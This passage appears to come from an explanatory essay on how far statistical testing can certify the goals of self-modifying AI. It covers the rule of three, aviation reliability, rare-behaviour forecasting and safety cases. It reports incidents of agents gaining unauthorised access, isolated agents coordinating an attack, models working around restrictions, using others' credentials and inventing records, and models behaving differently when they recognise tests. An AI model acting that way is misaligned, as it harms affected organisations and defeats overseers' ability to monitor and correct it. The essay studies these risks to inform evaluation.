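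The AI's decisions may also change the source of cases. If a new version orders more insulin, the hospital may start treating more diabetic patients, and a test on last year's cases won't cover them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to deal with this. The gate subtracts a penalty from the measured gain, based on how much the change shifts the results. But the developers need to know how sensitive the data are to the AI's behaviour, and Sengupta leaves open whether the lifetime guarantee survives when the AI influences its own tests. Sengupta also left this gate out of the main experiments on software tasks because it took too long to run.

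Finally, the evaluator needs protection. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers couldn't see its checker, but the checker relied on those markers. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't edit. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows some changes to the local evaluator, but only when its results differ from those of a real-world evaluator, and it calls for separate rules for such changes. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument before anyone changes the evaluator or the gate, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't cover new ones. This requirement seriously restricts systems such as Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.

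The theorem behind the Statistical Gödel Machine doesn't depend on what the tests measure. We could test whether each modification keeps the goal close enough to the original, instead of whether it is an improvement, and the error levels would add up in the same way. Database edits that leave the score unchanged could then pass.

The developers would need a way to measure how far a version's goals are from the original ones and, as with any method of correcting drift, a record of the original that the AI couldn't alter. The test cases would have to include situations in which the old and new goals lead to different actions, and the AI would have to behave the same way in tests as it does when nobody is testing it. For the hospital AI, the test cases could start with an independent list of patients and some simulated transfers between hospitals, but the developers would know to include these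 only if someone had already thought of the ambulances.

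## What testing can show about rare failures

Once someone has thought of the ambulances, developers can test for them, but passing every test shows only that a failure is rare, and how rare depends on the number of tests. The hospital AI makes forty thousand edits, so the risk of failure needs to be as low as about one in four million per edit, and showing that takes a great many tests.

### The rule of three

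If each test is an independent trial with the same probability p of failure, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n, as in the accumulation formula. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be, so we look for the p at which its chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

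p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* states that after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in four million takes 12 million such tests, and one in a billion takes three billion. If one of the trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a series of n tests would reveal at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The chance that this particular AI is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a higher rate was before testing.

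The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the checker catches only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 30/n. And the trials have to be independent and similar to real use. For example, ten thousand rewordings of one question about insulin are closer to one independent trial than to ten thousand.

### Aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

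Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

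Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 fixes, but Butler and Finelli calculated that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

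Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that are slow in use but quick to test. Their aircraft system handled ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the same target would take only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because flight control systems receive inputs far more often, but decisions about self-modification might be rare enough for it to apply. If an AI replaced its planner once a month, its developers would have plenty of time to test between replacements, and they could run thousands of copies in parallel. A large AI company could perhaps run billions of short trials, but it would still have to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

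### How earlier evidence changes the sum

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the test results. If the engineers begin with no opinion about the system's failure rate and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

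Earlier evidence works like extra hours of testing. In a simple version of their formula, evidence worth b hours gives

P(no failure for another t hours) = (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t).

Suppose the engineers want a 50% chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. Then b, which represents what they believed before the test, has to be 999,000, so nearly all their confidence has to come from that prior belief.

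A developer might cite its record with earlier products as evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a method has worked every time in n projects, and we began with no opinion of it, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is therefore one in twelve. This assumes the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They found that combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence, though not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

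Evidence that the system may be perfect, in Rushby's sense of never failing, is more useful. Suppose the developers of the hospital AI have good grounds to be 90% sure that it never fails, and it then passes 10,000 tests. The chance that it fails on the next case is at most about one in 250,000, whatever its failure rate would be if the developers are wrong. Without the earlier evidence, the chance would be about one in 10,000. But the chance of at least one failure over the next million cases could still be 9.5%, because the tests would probably have missed a fault that causes a failure once in 200,000 cases.

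Self-modification makes it harder to rely on any of this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can trust the repaired program as much as the old one only if they are confident the fix added no new fault. They thought engineers could gain that confidence only by running the new version for a long time. Similarly, the hospital AI's clean record before edit 500 is evidence about the version after it only if there is some reason to think the edit did not change the goal.

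### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records a pass or a fail and throws away everything else. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. They call the probability of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

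1. Draw a few hundred or a few thousand queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or, for a fixed harmful text, by calculating its probability directly from the model.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a trend to them.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected in use.

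Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The trend is a power law,

−ln Q(n) = C/n^k,

where the fit supplies C and k. For example, suppose that −ln Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold:

| Rarity of the query | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

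Developers could measure the first two rows with a thousand queries and might never see a harmful answer. The last two rows are forecasts, which predict that a harmful answer is likely once the model has received 100,000 queries. The curve is based on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

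"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" first covers forecasts of when Claude models would give out instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 test queries were used to forecast the risk over 90,000 queries in use, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest query was off by a factor of about 50 on average, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of using only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

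A second experiment was more relevant to goals. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned. One question was whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. Even when no instruction in the test set had led the model to choose the misaligned answer, the researchers could forecast how often instructions in the larger set would do so. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method.

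A forecast that is off by a factor of 11 can serve as an early warning, but not as a guarantee. If the hospital AI's forecast risk is one in four million and the forecast is 50 times too low, the real risk is one in 80,000. The method doesn't give an upper limit on its error, and Jones and colleagues leave estimates of uncertainty to later work. They checked forecasts for sets of queries up to a thousand times as large as the test set. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of questions, and caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

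The trend also has to be smooth. Suppose a model behaves perfectly until it sees proof that nobody is watching, and then misbehaves every time. Its elicitation probability jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 with no intermediate values, so the ten highest values in a test would give no warning. Estimates from a network's internals might detect such a jump, but they don't yet work for large trained networks.

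Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes AI auditors that alter a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search finds failures much faster than random trials, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the auditor's conditions will arise in use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter and can miss important ones by looking in the wrong place.

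### Why a goal is harder to test than a fault

An AI with a wrong goal can still produce the right output almost every time. On days when nobody is in transit, the hospital AI's orders are equally likely whether it cares about all patients or only those on its list, so by Bayes' rule, observing those days doesn't change the odds between the two goals. If the two goals call for different orders on one day in 10,000, a test covering 10,000 random days has a 37% chance of including none of the days on which they differ.

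Simulated transfers would tell these two goals apart much faster, but nobody can list all the goals that a trained network might have learned.

Testing is even less informative if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real cases, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99.9% of the time. It would fail an average of one test in 100,000 and have about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 in a row. If it passed them all, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate, but the true rate in real cases would be about 33 times as high. If the model recognised every test, no amount of testing would reveal the problem.

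Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggested that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test used at a gate might still show which of two versions is safer even when the failure rates it measures are wrong.

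The tests also go out of date. OpenAI reports that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because more capable models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem too convenient. OpenAI now also builds tests from real conversations, but it has to simulate the responses of any tools the model uses, and inconsistencies in those responses can show the model that it is being tested. A self-improving AI would make its developers' tests obsolete in the same way, perhaps after only a few changes to itself.

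### How test behaviour carried over in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed the limits of using behaviour in tests to predict behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. In these cases, the model had reason to think that its actions had no real consequences, but they affected real systems.

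The same investigation shows how hard it is to turn incidents into a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million and found all four but nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. Neither figure is the failure rate, partly because about 98% of the larger set had no sign of internet access, so the models in those transcripts had no opportunity to fail in this way. All four cases also came from evaluations that one outside partner had built, so they weren't independent trials. And the first search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, including the one with the fourth case.

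METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how agents that OpenAI was testing had coordinated an attack on another company over several days. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal much about what a thousand of them will do together.

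In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some of them on real government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises most of them as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the models involved was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already written in its risk report on that model that it seemed to be the best-aligned model the company had released, but sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. It is encouraging that the report identified the tendency correctly, but nobody could have predicted from it where the tendency would next appear.

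These cases are evidence about conduct more than about goals. A model that gets around a restriction to finish its task may have a hidden aim, or it may have the intended aim but give too little weight to the rules. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had documented 44 cases in May 2026 in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to ask what motives drove such behaviour and how training produced them. Counting incidents can't answer those questions, and calculating a rate would also require the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved.

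### What developers now claim

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies at the forefront of AI should be able to explain, with a safety case, why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

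OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, and depended heavily on containment instead.

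The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is organised much as Littlewood and Strigini would recommend. It starts with prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. Then it turns to tests of the model itself.

Anthropic states the conclusions of its risk assessments in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic called the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. It called the risk for Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview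 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". Two months later the company raised its broad estimate to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

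None of these ratings sets a numerical limit on the chance that a model has misaligned goals, and neither does OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment. A reader can't tell whether going from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk. That makes it hard to check the ratings against what happens later, or to add up the risk over successive models. But any number would be mostly judgement at present, and "one in 10,000" might inspire more confidence than the evidence justifies.

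The ratings also concern catastrophic actions rather than goals. A model with a bad goal may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, or safeguards may stop it. Anthropic can therefore consistently call the risk low while acknowledging, as it did in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, that current models may have flawed values. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude not to undermine human oversight. But a low risk of catastrophe from today's model is weak evidence about the risk from a more capable successor that inherits the same flaw.

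### Whether different kinds of evidence add up

The hopeful view is that developers don't have to rely on any one test. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, access to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward subversion.
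- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A bad goal would have to get past checks on all four to escape notice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad goal, each check misses such a goal 20% of the time, and the checks never reject a good model. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss a bad goal with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The chance that a model has a bad goal after passing all four is then about 0.018%, or one in 5,600. Ten such checks would lower it to about one in 90 million, without requiring any single check to be very good or anyone to run billions of trials.

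Suppose that 5% of bad goals are invisible to every check, perhaps because the model recognises all the tests and doesn't reveal its reasoning. Each check still misses 20% of bad goals overall. After four passes, the chance of a bad goal is about 0.56%, roughly thirty times the earlier figure. Passing ten checks instead of four hardly helps, because no number of passes can bring the chance below about 0.55%.

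Checks can overlap in this way even when separate teams design them. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the aviation practice of having several teams write the same program independently and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose each version fails on 10% of the hard inputs, which make up 1% of the total, and on 0.01% of the rest. Two versions then fail together about 80 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For tests of an AI's goals, the hard cases are those where the AI understands the situation better than the testers do.

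The METR investigation had a shared blind spot of this kind. The researchers had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught one. The analysis could also go wrong without deliberate deception. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

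Varied evidence helps most when the checks would fail for different reasons. A study of what training rewarded doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test, but a second set of simulated tasks probably does. OpenAI claims only that its three approaches together provide stronger evidence than any one alone, which is right even if they overlap a good deal. It also warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

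Developers could measure the overlap by deliberately training models with bad goals and counting how many get past every check. But the rule of three applies here too. If the checks catch all of a hundred such models, the share they miss could still be as high as 3%. With a 10% chance of a bad goal to begin with, a model that passes could still have a risk of up to about 0.3%. To bring the upper limit on the missed share below one in a million, the checks would have to catch all of about three million such models, each as good at hiding its goal as the AI the developers were worried about.
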